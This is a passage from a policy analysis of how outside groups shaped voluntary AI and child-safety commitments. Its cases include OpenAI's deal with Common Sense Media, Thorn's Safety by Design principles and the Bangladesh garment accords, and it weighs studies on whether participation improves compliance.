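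Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation. Two of its former allies, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, objected that the text protected children only from "severe harms", which left out emotional distress. John Bennett of the California Initiative complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Common Sense Media had negotiated without the other advocates it had been working with. He also pointed out that later changes would need two-thirds of the legislature. For OpenAI, a deal with one respected charity was easier to reach than a deal with the whole coalition, and it also divided the opposition. As of April, OpenAI was the campaign committee's only funder and had pledged $10 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Parents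 & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

On 31 August, before the November election, the legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it ten days later. Its main terms are time limits for minors, built-in mental-health resources, safety plans, and a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Companies must also determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

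OpenAI helped defeat a chatbot bill in 2025 but supported this one. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised its "meaningful safeguards", and the company told Gizmodo that the bill built on measures OpenAI had already supported, including the joint ballot text. The charity's threat probably contributed to the change, since it had led OpenAI to negotiate in January. But Raine's parents were suing the company by then, which would have made opposing another child-safety bill awkward anyway.

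OpenAI may also have feared that chatbots would otherwise be regulated like social media, which would clearly have been worse for the company. Its letter to Newsom commended the bill for recognising that "AI is not social media". The day Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed a law requiring social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

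OpenAI may have shaped the final bill too. Three days before it passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue AI companies. Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman had any part in the change.

### Thorn and the Safety by Design commitments

Outside groups are rarely credited as authors of voluntary AI commitments, but the Safety by Design principles of April 2024 are an exception. They aim to prevent people from using AI to make sexual images of children or sexually harm them in other ways. Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, wrote the paper that sets them out together with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, and some of the participating companies. The principles cover a model's whole life, from keeping abuse material out of the training data to testing for child safety before release.

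According to Thorn (2025), eleven companies had signed by March 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta later stayed out of the Paris Call, but since they signed this agreement, outside authorship alone evidently does not deter them.

Thorn could not threaten a strike or a ballot, but it had expertise that most developers lacked, and parents and legislators might respect its endorsement. Companies also largely wanted what it was asking for, because abuse material is illegal, no major developer hopes to profit from it, and a scandal would be ruinous. Thorn sells software for detecting such material, so some of the companies are potential customers. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, but also to want strict rules on detection.

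The only recorded disagreement was over how often companies should report their progress. Thorn, which drafted the principles, and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly. Portnoff writes in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic did so, all much smaller than the best-known signatories. The others, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to annual reports, and Stability AI promised its first for 2025.

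The reports are weak evidence of compliance because companies supplied the information themselves. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) explains that some met the requirement with transparency documents they already had. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) cites "real wins" from the first year, but Thorn launched the initiative and recruited its signatories, so it is not an ideal judge of the initiative's success.

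Incomplete uptake is another problem. Elon Musk's xAI is not on Thorn's list of signatories. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating after users got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. If signatories turn out to have had fewer such scandals, that could be because companies that were already more careful were more likely to sign.

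### Leverage and severe risks

| Outsiders | What they could offer or threaten | Company's known opening position | Result | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Political goodwill | None on record | Training, feedback sessions, neutrality | Jobs |
| Writers Guild | A strike | Annual meetings | Enforceable limits on AI in scriptwriting | Jobs, pay and credit |
| DeepMind staff | Resignations, publicity, possibly a strike | Lifelong ban on criticism | Ban eased for new hires; union vote pending | Military use |
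| Common Sense Media | A ballot measure | Roughly existing law | Joint measure with audits, then a state law | Children |
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human | Expertise and endorsement | None on record | Shared principles and progress reports | Child sexual abuse material |

The studios and OpenAI moved furthest from their opening positions, and both faced a threat that could do them serious harm. Outsiders who offered goodwill and expertise got terms that companies could easily accept. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since failed negotiations tend to stay unknown, but they fit the argument that outsiders need something to withhold to get a company to accept terms it dislikes.

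None of the agreements deals with severe risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. The ethics body that DeepMind's staff want might consider such risks, but their campaign is mainly about military use. Workers elsewhere at Google have petitioned about jobs, as TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reports.

This is partly because people with leverage tend to have a particular interest to defend. Screenwriters will strike over their pay, and parents will vote to protect their children. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so no existing union or user group focuses on preventing one.

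Ballot initiatives could in principle lead to agreements on severe risks too. Another initiative proposed in California would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of a model that it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters. There appears to be no record of a developer offering that initiative's sponsors a deal like the one OpenAI offered Common Sense Media. A company has little reason to bargain over a measure until the measure looks likely to reach the ballot and pass.

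Developers' own staff are the other candidates, since many of them worry about severe risks. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States care more about existential risk than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. Staff may not have long to organise. DeepMind's union supporters want to unionise now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

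## Whether parties keep agreements they helped to make

A group that wins a strict clause has gained little if developers then ignore it. Supporters of wide participation often say that people are readier to keep a rule they helped to make. Applied to AI commitments, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. (Say) Parties keep an agreement better when they had a say in it.
2. (Inclusion) Including outside representatives gives more people a say.
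3. (Compliance) So including outside representatives makes developers keep their commitments better.

The argument equivocates, because (Say) is about the people who have to keep the agreement, while (Inclusion) is about campaigners, workers and users, who mostly have no commitments to keep. Developers already have a say, since a voluntary agreement binds only those who agree to it. (Say) therefore gives no reason to expect better compliance from developers when a union joins the talks.

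There are really three claims here, and they need separate evidence:

- (Own say) A party complies more when it had a say itself.
- (Mediator) A party complies more when a mediator helped to reach the agreement.
- (Others' say) A party complies more when other affected groups took part as well.

Only (Others' say) directly supports adding outside representatives, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. The main studies come from Vietnamese factories, university laboratories, small claims courts and civil wars, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

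### Factories that commented on a safety rule

The best evidence for (Own say) among companies comes from Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (2019). They ran an experiment with 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi that worked with dangerous chemicals. Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle such chemicals. The draft required firms, for example, to provide somewhere to wash off splashes and to keep welding well away from chemical stores. Between October 2014 and January 2015, representatives of the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government, visited every firm.

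Firms were randomly assigned to one of three groups for the visit. A control group of 388 firms watched a video about the chamber's general work on regulation. Another 295 received the draft and watched a video explaining 11 of its clauses. The remaining 517 also received the draft and watched the video explaining the clauses, and the chamber then asked them what the clauses would cost and how the ministry could improve them. A firm that studies a draft in order to comment on it also learns what the rule requires, so this design separates the effect of being consulted from the effect of being informed.

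About 13 months later, the chamber offered each firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert who did not know how the experiment worked. Of the 830 firms that took part in this second round, 38% met the expert and answered the survey but then refused to show the factory floor.

Firms asked for comments were eight to ten percentage points more likely to let the expert in. They also met 40% of the clauses that applied to them, compared with 35% for firms that had only received information and 36% for the control group. After adjusting for differences such as size and sector, Malesky and Taussig estimate the effect of consultation on compliance at 5.5 percentage points. Because of how they coded the groups, that estimate compares consulted firms only with firms that received information. The gap between consulted firms and the control group is nearer four points.

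The compliance result depends heavily on how the researchers scored firms that refused access. Nobody could inspect these firms, so they were counted as complying with nothing. Firms that let the expert in met 61% of the clauses on average. If consultation raised access by eight percentage points but changed nothing in the factories, it would still raise the measured compliance rate by about five points (8% of 61), which is nearly the whole effect.

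Malesky and Taussig tested this assumption. The effect stays statistically significant if the refusing firms met up to 32% of the clauses, and it disappears at around 60%. Another of their methods, which makes extreme assumptions in each direction, gives a range from a rise of 7.8 points to a fall of 5.9. It is reasonable to suspect that the firms that refused entry were hiding violations, and they were also less likely to think well of the regulation. But the experiment doesn't show how much less they complied.

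Access is therefore the firmer finding, although the researchers had not listed it as a measure of compliance in their preregistered plan. It is also arguably the more interesting finding for AI, because the Vietnamese firms let in an expert who could recognise a violation, and an outside evaluator can do little with a model that the developer won't let it examine properly.

#### Being asked and being heard

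Better information doesn't seem to explain why consultation worked. By the second visit, 45% of the firms that had only received information remembered hearing of the draft, compared with 20% of the control group, yet they complied no better than the control group. The researchers also sent 97 of these firms the government's report responding to comments, but consulted firms still scored 6.8 points higher than those 97.

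Changes to the rule don't seem to explain the effect on compliance either. Only 28% of the consulted firms offered a comment specific enough for the ministry to use, and comments led directly to changes in just three cases. When Malesky and Taussig dropped the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effect grew to 13 points. When they also allowed for differences between individual auditors, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

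The study's explanation is that firms came to see the government as a more legitimate regulator because it had asked for their views. Before the experiment, about half the firms agreed that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose by 24 percentage points among consulted firms and by 17 among the rest. This is a single survey question, and the large rise among firms that nobody had consulted suggests that the chamber's visit itself accounted for much of the increase.

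If the explanation is right, firms responded to being invited, whether or not they had anything to say. That is uncomfortable for anyone who values participation as a way to improve the rules, because a convenor could get the same benefit by asking for comments and ignoring most of them, at least until the participants noticed.

Frontier developers would probably not respond in the same way. The effect in Vietnam was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which the country's policy-makers usually overlook. The owner of a small factory may well be impressed to be consulted at all, but an AI company whose chief executive meets with the president is used to being consulted and would learn nothing new about its standing from another consultation.

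Malesky and Taussig had hoped to include another group of firms, which would have been told that similar firms had been consulted. That would have come closer to testing (Others' say), but they dropped the group when the sample was smaller than planned. Even this group would have heard only about consultation with other businesses, not with workers, who had the most to gain from the regulation.

### Players who voted for their own rule

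Outside the laboratory, selection effects make it hard to tell whether choosing a rule makes people follow it. A town that votes for a recycling scheme, for example, probably already had more people who were keen to recycle. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman found a way to deal with this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010).

In one experiment, students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. The players then voted on whether to change the payoffs so that a player no longer earned more by exploiting a cooperative partner. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes or make the choice itself, so some groups played with the new payoffs because they had voted for them and others because the computer had imposed them. The change increased cooperation more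 when the players had chosen it.

Random choice by the computer solves only part of the problem, because groups that vote for a rule contain more of its supporters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supporters cooperate 80% of the time and opponents 40%, whether the group voted for the rule or the computer imposed it. If supporters make up three-quarters of the players in groups that voted for the rule, those groups will cooperate 70% of the time. If supporters make up half of the players in groups on which the computer imposed it, those groups will cooperate 60% of the time. The ten-point difference would look like an effect of voting but would come entirely from the larger share of supporters.

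To correct for this, researchers can work out how each type of voter behaves under each arrangement, then weight the results for both arrangements by each type's share of the whole population. In the illustration, both would come out at 60%. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, applied such weights to the 2010 data and still found an effect of voting. But it found no effect in a new experiment in which people did a real task and their earnings did not depend on how hard others worked.

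One possible explanation for the contrast is that the vote reassured people about how others would behave. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a mistake if your partner is going to exploit you, so it helps to know that most of your group wanted a rule against exploitation. The vote offers no such reassurance in a task where nobody else's effort matters to you. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish this explanation, but it is simpler than supposing that people generally like rules they have voted on.

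AI developers are in something like the first position, since a safety test costs a company more when its rivals skip it. Drafting a text together could reassure each developer that the others sincerely want the rule. But the reassurance would have to come from the rivals, because Google can learn very little about what OpenAI will do from a consumer group's enthusiasm for a testing clause.

The experiment also differs greatly from corporate decision-making. The students played for small sums and had no shareholders. The rule changed their payoffs automatically, whereas a developer that signs a voluntary commitment still faces the same commercial temptation to break it.

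### Debtors who settled with a mediator

Most of the evidence for (Mediator) in this section comes from small claims courts, where people sue over modest sums, usually without lawyers. Maine began offering mediation in some of these courts in 1977. In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) studied 403 contested cases from six courts where claims were capped at $800. The project's first report, *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (1981), compared three courts that offered mediation with three that did not.

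The researchers interviewed the parties a month or two after the hearing. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they checked again 6 to 18 months after the case ended. In the 316 cases that left the defendant owing money, 81% of defendants who had settled with a mediator paid in full, compared with 45% of those who had gone straight to a judge. The share who paid nothing was 7% after mediation and 35% after a judge's decision.

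Nobody assigned these cases at random, so the people who chose mediation might have been more cooperative to begin with. McEwen and Maiman argue that this explains little, because many parties had no real choice. Some judges sent every contested case to a mediator, and on some days no mediator was free. When the parties had chosen mediation, 82% of defendants paid in full, compared with 78% when the court had required it. These percentages leave out people who refused to settle, but roughly three-quarters of mediations produced a settlement whether or not the parties had chosen mediation.

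For voluntary commitments, mediated agreements should be compared with settlements reached without a mediator, rather than with judges' rulings, the better-known comparison. Developers who sign a commitment have already agreed to it, whereas a judge can order people to pay without their agreement, and McEwen and Maiman regard consent as the most important difference between mediation and a trial. Comparing the two kinds of settlement shows what a mediator adds when the parties are already willing. Only 48% of defendants who settled without a mediator, often in the corridor before their case came up, paid in full.

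That gap is striking, but it is based on only 29 corridor settlements. In 25 of those, the defendant was a private individual, and individuals paid less reliably than businesses in every kind of case. Among individuals alone, 73% paid in full after mediation and 40% after settling by themselves. The gap is still large, but the 40% figure is based on just 25 people.

#### Vidmar's objection

Neil Vidmar, who studied a small claims court in Ontario, thought that the cases differed from the start (*The Small Claims Court*, 1984). He pointed out that some defendants admit owing part of the money before anyone hears the case. Someone sued for $750 may accept that they owe $500 and dispute only the rest. Such people are more likely both to settle and to pay, so mediation may get credit for payments they made because they already felt obliged to.

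McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, reanalyzed the Ontario figures by whether defendants had admitted owing anything. Among those who had, 93% paid at least part after mediation and 84% after a trial. Among those who had denied owing anything, all paid at least part after mediation, compared with 48% after a trial. They concluded that mediation still mattered, most of all for defendants who had denied the debt. But this conclusion is fragile because only eight defendants had denied the debt and settled through mediation.

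Vidmar (1987) was also unconvinced that consent explained the payments. *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* reports that his team watched 204 mediated hearings, in which mediators hinted at the need to pay and the possible penalties for not paying. In the 73 trials the team watched, the judges never discussed payment. If a mediator gets people to pay by warning them about the consequences, it is misleading to credit the consensual nature of the process. Vidmar accepted that neither his data nor the data from Maine could settle the matter.

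The same objection applies to AI. A clause that a developer was already going to follow is like a debt that the defendant has admitted. If signers complied very well with mediated AI commitments, we would need to know how many of the clauses described what they already did.

#### No clear difference in Boston

A later study found a much smaller effect. Wissler, in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995), interviewed 281 people from 221 cases in four Boston-area courts. This table compares the share of defendants who paid in full in those courts with the figures from Maine.

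| How the case ended | Maine | Boston area |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with a mediator | 81% of 114 | 62% of 56 |
| Settlement without a mediator | 48% of 29 | Not studied |
| Judge's decision after mediation failed | 61% of 36 | 71% of 38 |
| Judge's decision without mediation | 45% of 137 | 60% of 55 |

In Boston, mediation made no statistically significant difference to payment. After mediation, 18% of defendants paid nothing, compared with 31% of those who went straight to a judge, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Defendants who had settled also didn't feel more obliged to pay.

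In the Boston study, far fewer people agreed to an interview after a trial than after mediation. In two of the courts, where Wissler had to request interviews by post, only 16% of those who had gone straight to trial completed one. If defendants who had paid were more willing to be interviewed, the study would overstate how many paid after a trial. That can't fully explain the result, because people whose mediation had failed responded at a normal rate and their defendants paid just as well. The shorter follow-up of 6 to 12 weeks doesn't explain it either, because in Maine the gap was already wide at the first interview, when 73% had paid in full after mediation and 35% after a trial.

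#### Promises that are easier to keep

Mediated settlements in Maine also averaged a smaller share of the original claim (55%) than judges' awards did (80%). Defendants in both Maine and Boston were more likely to pay small sums than large ones, so mediation may have raised compliance partly by lowering the amount owed. Similarly, an AI developer might keep a commitment because the mediator had persuaded the other parties to accept weaker terms.

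A weaker promise can still be worth having if people keep it. With mediation, 81% of defendants paying 55% of a claim comes to very roughly 44% of the money claimed, ignoring part-payments. Without it, 45% of defendants paying 80% comes to 36%. Claimants therefore probably did no worse with mediation. The result would differ in Boston, where mediation hardly changed the rate of payment.

Settlements were also more likely to include a schedule of instalments or immediate payment (58%, compared with 27% of cases decided by a judge). Both arrangements made it more likely that the defendant would pay something. In 14 cases the plaintiff also took on an obligation, such as repairing the disputed swimming pool, and all 14 defendants paid in full.

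After allowing for these terms, McEwen and Maiman still found that defendants were about 11 percentage points more likely to pay something after settling than after a judge's decision. But this estimate combines settlements reached with and without a mediator, so it supports the importance of consent in general but doesn't show whether mediators made a difference. Among defendants who paid something, whether they had settled or received a judge's decision no longer clearly predicted whether they paid in full.

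### Civil society groups in peace agreements

Research on civil wars comes closest to testing whether giving outsiders a say affects how well the parties keep an agreement. Churches, trade unions, women's organisations and human rights groups sometimes take part in peace processes alongside the government and the rebel army. In *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) observed that such groups are rarely included in the negotiations themselves. They accepted that leaving these groups out may make talks simpler, but worried about what happens to an agreement that doesn't reflect their interests.

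*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) was the first statistical study of whether peace lasts longer when civil society is included in the agreement. The figures here come from a summary published by the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources. The study covers 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004, of which 28 included civil society in some way. The risk that peace would break down between the signatories was 64% lower for those 28. Peace counted as broken once fighting between the signatories killed more than 25 people in a year.

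A 64% lower risk means that agreements broke down at 36% of the rate, not that 64% more of them lasted. If, hypothetically, agreements without civil society broke down at a rate of 10% a year, those with civil society would break down at 3.6% a year. After five years, about 59% of the agreements without civil society would still be in force, compared with 83% of those with it. If including civil society caused that difference, the benefit would be very large.

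#### What counted as inclusion

An agreement counted as including civil society if such groups had helped to draft it or if its text gave them a role afterwards. A church that argued over clauses for a year counted the same as one that the text only invited to help with reconciliation. This seriously limits the finding's use for anyone deciding whether to let campaigners draft an AI commitment, because the whole effect could come from groups that never saw a draft and worked on carrying out the agreement.

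Political parties were also included in 22 of the 28 agreements that included civil society, which leaves only six with civil society and no party. Nilsson found that peace was more likely to last when both were involved. Parties can win votes, pass laws and perhaps join a government, so some of the credit for lasting peace may belong to organisations with far more power than a typical campaign group.

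The effect was also stronger in non-democracies, perhaps because inclusion matters most where people have few other ways to be heard. Campaigners who want to influence an AI company in California or London can already lobby legislators, sue or talk to the press, so taking part in the drafting may add less.

#### Who gets a seat

Nilsson controlled for economic development and for the length and intensity of each war, and the effect of including civil society groups in peace talks remained. But these groups don't join talks at random. In a country where unions and churches are strong enough to join, they might be able to restrain both armies even if they stayed out.

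Later research makes this worry more specific. *Pushing the doors open* used monthly data on peacemaking in Africa and the Americas from 1989 to 2018 to study what gets unarmed groups included, and found that civil society protests made inclusion more likely. A movement that can organize large protests before an agreement can probably do so again when one side threatens to break it, whether or not the movement helped draft it.

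The bias could also run the other way, because a mediator who distrusts both armies may work especially hard to bring in other groups. Agreements with civil society would then include more of the difficult cases, and the true benefit would be larger than the measured one. Nobody has randomly assigned civil society to peace talks, so researchers can't tell from statistics alone which bias is stronger. Nilsson (2026), in *Impact of civil society on peace agreements*, still lists the reasons for inclusion among the topics that need more research.

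In a related result, a University of Birmingham project found that United Nations leadership, together with provisions to include women in postwar society, was associated with a 37% lower probability that the conflict would return. That figure combines the effects of the provisions and of a powerful organisation with money and troops. The provisions also concern what an agreement promises women, who may not have been present when the parties wrote it.

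#### Peace is only one of the promises

The most important difference from AI may be what these studies measure. A peace agreement contains many promises, on land, elections, policing and minority rights. Nilsson tested whether the signatories kept the central one, which was to stop fighting each other.

In Guatemala, dozens of organisations sent proposals to the peace negotiators through a civil society assembly, and some of what they wanted reached the final accords. The war ended in 1996 and has not resumed, but many of the promised reforms never happened. In 1999 voters rejected the constitutional changes that several of those reforms needed. The agreement was a success if measured by battle deaths, but an Indigenous organisation that had spent two years on the clauses about Indigenous rights might have judged it differently.

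A return to war is also impossible to conceal, unlike many breaches of an AI commitment. Civil society may help to keep the peace because people can see a breach and respond at once. If so, we should expect outside groups to do much less to get developers to keep commitments when they can't see the breaches.

### What could work on a company with billions at stake

These studies suggest several ways participation might lead to compliance. Those that depend on how people feel about an agreement seem least likely to work when a party has a large commercial interest in breaking it.

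#### Felt fairness

The evidence that people comply because a process felt fair is mixed even for small debts. In Maine, defendants who thought the outcome fair were more likely to pay something. In Boston, people found mediation fairer than a trial, mostly because it was thorough and let them tell their side, but mediation made no clear difference to whether defendants paid. In Ontario, Vidmar found no link between fairness and payment, though the sample was small.

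A company's executives might honour a promise partly because they thought the process behind it was fair. But they also have to explain to investors why a finished model hasn't been released, and keeping the promise would cost far more than anything a debtor in Maine faced. Their sense of fairness is most likely to prevail when keeping the promise costs little, and in those cases the developer would probably have kept it anyway.

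Adding outsiders could make the process feel less fair to developers. During the drafting of the European code, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the companies that build models. If being heard makes people comply, a developer that feels unheard might comply less.

Fairness could matter more to a developer's staff, who do the testing and write the reports. If colleagues or a respected research group helped to write a safety procedure, an engineer may take it more seriously and be less willing to skip it when a manager is in a hurry. This could happen even if the company itself cared only about its schedule, but none of these studies tests it.

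#### Better information

Frontier developers have lawyers who can read a two-page text, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be their main reason for breaking commitments, though it does lead some organisations to break rules. Even among Vietnamese firms that had barely heard of the regulation, providing information did not improve compliance.

Information could still help by improving the text. Defendants in the Maine settlements were more likely to pay at least some of the money when the settlement named a date or a first payment. An outside representative can help produce such specific terms by asking who will run the test, by what date, and what the company will publish afterwards. A developer that is happy with a vague promise has no reason to ask these questions, and a convenor who is about to hold a signing ceremony may prefer not to.

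#### A promise in front of witnesses

McEwen and Maiman suggest that mediation makes a promise partly public, because the mediator watches the parties make and sign it. That may well put pressure on people to keep a promise they would otherwise have made in private. But AI developers make their promises in front of the world's press, so a few more witnesses are unlikely to add much pressure.

Outsiders who helped draft a commitment could later report what the parties meant by its wording. Suppose a text promises "robust" controls, and a developer later says that an annual staff survey is enough. A campaigner who was present when the parties discussed the word could say that everyone had agreed it meant testing by an independent team. This works only if the rules of the talks allow participants to speak afterwards, which confidentiality like that of the Dumfries House talks would prevent.

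#### Obligations on both sides

In Maine, 14 defendants paid in full after the other side had also taken on an obligation. That is too few to prove anything, but mutual obligations have some promise for AI. Most voluntary commitments place obligations on developers and few on anyone else. A testing organisation could promise to finish its evaluation within three weeks if the developer provided access by an agreed date. The developer would then get a predictable schedule, which it values, and could no longer use the excuse that outside testing takes too long.

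Large stakes don't obviously undermine this mechanism, because the developer complies to get something it wants. But few user groups could offer anything comparable. Organisations with technical staff are best placed to do so, and they may not be the ones that represent workers or the public.

#### More watchers

The remaining possibility is that outside groups notice when a company breaks its word and put pressure on it. This could explain Nilsson's result, particularly since her measure includes groups whose role began after the signing. But Conciliation Resources says more research is needed on why inclusion helps in some cases and not in others, so this explanation is still a guess.

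Of these mechanisms, exposure depends least on a company's goodwill, because it can hurt even a developer that cares only about profit. But companies are more tempted to cheat when the stakes are high, so the penalty for being caught has to be high as well. A week of bad press may not be enough to make a company hold back a model worth billions.

However, people can monitor a commitment without having helped to draft it. Journalists, auditors and former employees can all expose broken promises, and codes in other industries have often relied on inspectors who had no part in drafting them. A group that helped to write a clause may understand it better, but without access to the company's internal information, it will be no better placed than anyone else to say whether the company is following it.

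The Vietnamese experiment gives a little reason to hope that consultation makes companies more willing to allow inspections. It would be unwise to count on this with AI developers, which have trade secrets to protect and which convenors routinely consult. Outside representatives who help with the drafting would probably do more for compliance by asking for access in the text itself, including who may inspect, what they may see and whether they may publish their findings.

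## Codes of conduct in other industries, written with and without outside groups

Campaigners who want AI commitments to include a right of inspection can cite a precedent in Bangladesh's garment industry. Since 2013, engineers have inspected factories there under an agreement that trade unions helped to write, and have published their findings. Two months after that agreement began, a group of mostly American companies set up a rival code that no unions signed. Both codes covered Bangladeshi garment factories after the Rana Plaza collapse, so comparing them gives better evidence of what outside authors add than most such comparisons do.

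### Two agreements for the same industry

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a voluntary industry standard shortly before the collapse.

*When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) traces the unions' agreement, the Accord, to a text that labour rights groups and Bangladeshi unions had drafted by 2012. That text needed the support of four companies and never got it. After the 2013 collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Outside groups had therefore written a strict code before enough companies would support it. After the collapse, companies could no longer refuse to sign without explaining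 themselves to customers who had just seen it on television.

Some American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, still refused, because the Accord was legally binding. They founded the Alliance instead.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Over 200 brands, two global union federations, eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands, nearly all North American |
| Governing body | Brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Four brand representatives, three outside experts and an independent chair; unions only advised |
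| What was legally binding | Funding, two years of continued buying from Bangladesh, arbitration | Payment of fees |
| Workers' complaints | Formal cases, which the Accord's staff decided | An anonymous telephone helpline |

The two bodies inspected factories in much the same way. They agreed on common standards based on Bangladesh's building code, used the same reporting template and accepted each other's inspections. Under both codes, the companies that signed mostly promised to make factory owners carry out repairs. Engineers examined a factory, its owner agreed to a repair schedule, and the brands stopped buying from owners who fell too far behind.

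### Similar repair rates

By early 2017, the Accord, which unions helped write, reported that 75% of the hazards found in its factories had been fixed, and the Alliance, written without unions, reported 75.2% (NYU Stern, *Bangladesh Factory Safety*, 2017). The two codes therefore had almost the same result on the main measure. Factories under both were slowest to repair structural faults, the kind that brought down Rana Plaza.

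Other measures favoured the Alliance. It listed 35% of its factories as behind schedule, while the Accord listed 94%. It counted 72 factories as completely finished. The Accord, with more than twice as many factories, counted seven, or 58 including those that had fixed only the faults from their first inspection. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, 93% of its repairs were complete and 428 factories had finished their original plans, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. By March 2018, the Accord had corrected and verified 74% of the high-risk violations at its current factories (97,235 of 131,953), according to Anner's *Binding Power* (2018).

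NYU Stern warns that the programmes collected their data differently, so the figures don't show that the companies did better alone. The Accord's 75%, for example, included repairs that factories had reported but nobody had yet verified. Its factories could also appear further behind schedule than the Alliance's because the Accord had set tighter deadlines, and new factories kept joining as brands found new suppliers.

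The Alliance was also more willing to drop factories. By April 2017 it had suspended 145, while the Accord had terminated 60. The published repair rates appear to cover only the factories that remained. If so, the Alliance's average rose partly because the worst performers had gone. Workers at the dropped factories may have remained in the same dangerous buildings, with no foreign buyer pressing for repairs.

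Many factories also supplied brands in both groups, so the two repair rates largely describe the same buildings. *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?* (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers, of whom 52.5% worked in factories covered by both agreements, 29% in factories covered by the Accord alone, and only 1.5% in factories covered by the Alliance alone.

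The survey is more useful for comparing covered factories with the rest. Among factories with at least 600 workers, 93% of workers in covered factories reported better building safety since Rana Plaza, compared with 60% in the others. Foreign brands may have chosen better-run suppliers to begin with, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap suggests that being under some serious inspection regime mattered more than which regime it was.

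### What the unions' seats changed

Comparing the Accord with the Alliance may miss one effect of the unions entirely, because the Accord also changed the Alliance. Donaghey and Reinecke, who conducted 69 interviews in Bangladesh and in the brands' home countries, describe a "levelling up". Students in the United States protested that the Alliance had no worker representatives, and the Alliance created a labour committee to advise its board. Nine months after the Alliance began, it added a rule, at the committee's request, against punishing workers who refused to enter unsafe buildings.

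The Alliance's protections were weaker than the Accord's, which it had copied. The Accord protected any worker who believed the building was unsafe, while the Alliance required "an imminent and serious danger". A factory that retaliated against workers lost every Accord brand as a customer, but the Alliance let each brand decide whether to drop the factory. If Donaghey and Reinecke are right, the unions the Alliance left out deserve some credit for its success, and a company code with no rival would have achieved less. Equal repair rates can't confirm or refute this, because the rates would also be equal if the Accord had pushed the Alliance to match it.

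The unions' clearest gain was the power to take a brand to arbitration, which they used twice in 2016. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* says the brands were accused of failing to make their suppliers fix hazards on time and failing to ensure that the suppliers could afford the work. IndustriALL is one of the union federations that brought the cases, so it is not a neutral source, but both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*.

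That money addressed a weakness in both codes, neither of which, NYU Stern points out, firmly obliged brands to pay for repairs. Bringing a factory up to standard cost an estimated $250,000 to $350,000. The Accord's clause on suppliers' finances at least gave the unions a basis for taking a brand to arbitration. Nobody could have brought such a case against an Alliance brand, which had bound itself only to pay its fees.

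#### Complaints and lost wages

The company-led system was often easier for an individual worker to use. The Alliance's helpline took 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, and about a fifth of the issues callers raised concerned safety, including locked exits and cracked walls. The Accord had received 67 complaints by the same month, 24 of them from unions.

But the Accord could do more to resolve a case. At one Dhaka factory, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members reported overloaded floors. The Accord investigated for six months, then ordered the factory to rehire them with back pay or lose future business with Accord brands, and the factory complied. At another factory, after a violent attack on union members, the owner refused a similar order and closed the business. The workers got their severance pay but lost their jobs.

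Complaints to the Accord later rose sharply, to 662 in 2018. Unions took the rise as a sign that workers trusted the system (Karim, 2019, *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit a high in 2018*). They may be right, but the Accord had resolved only about a third of the complaints it received.

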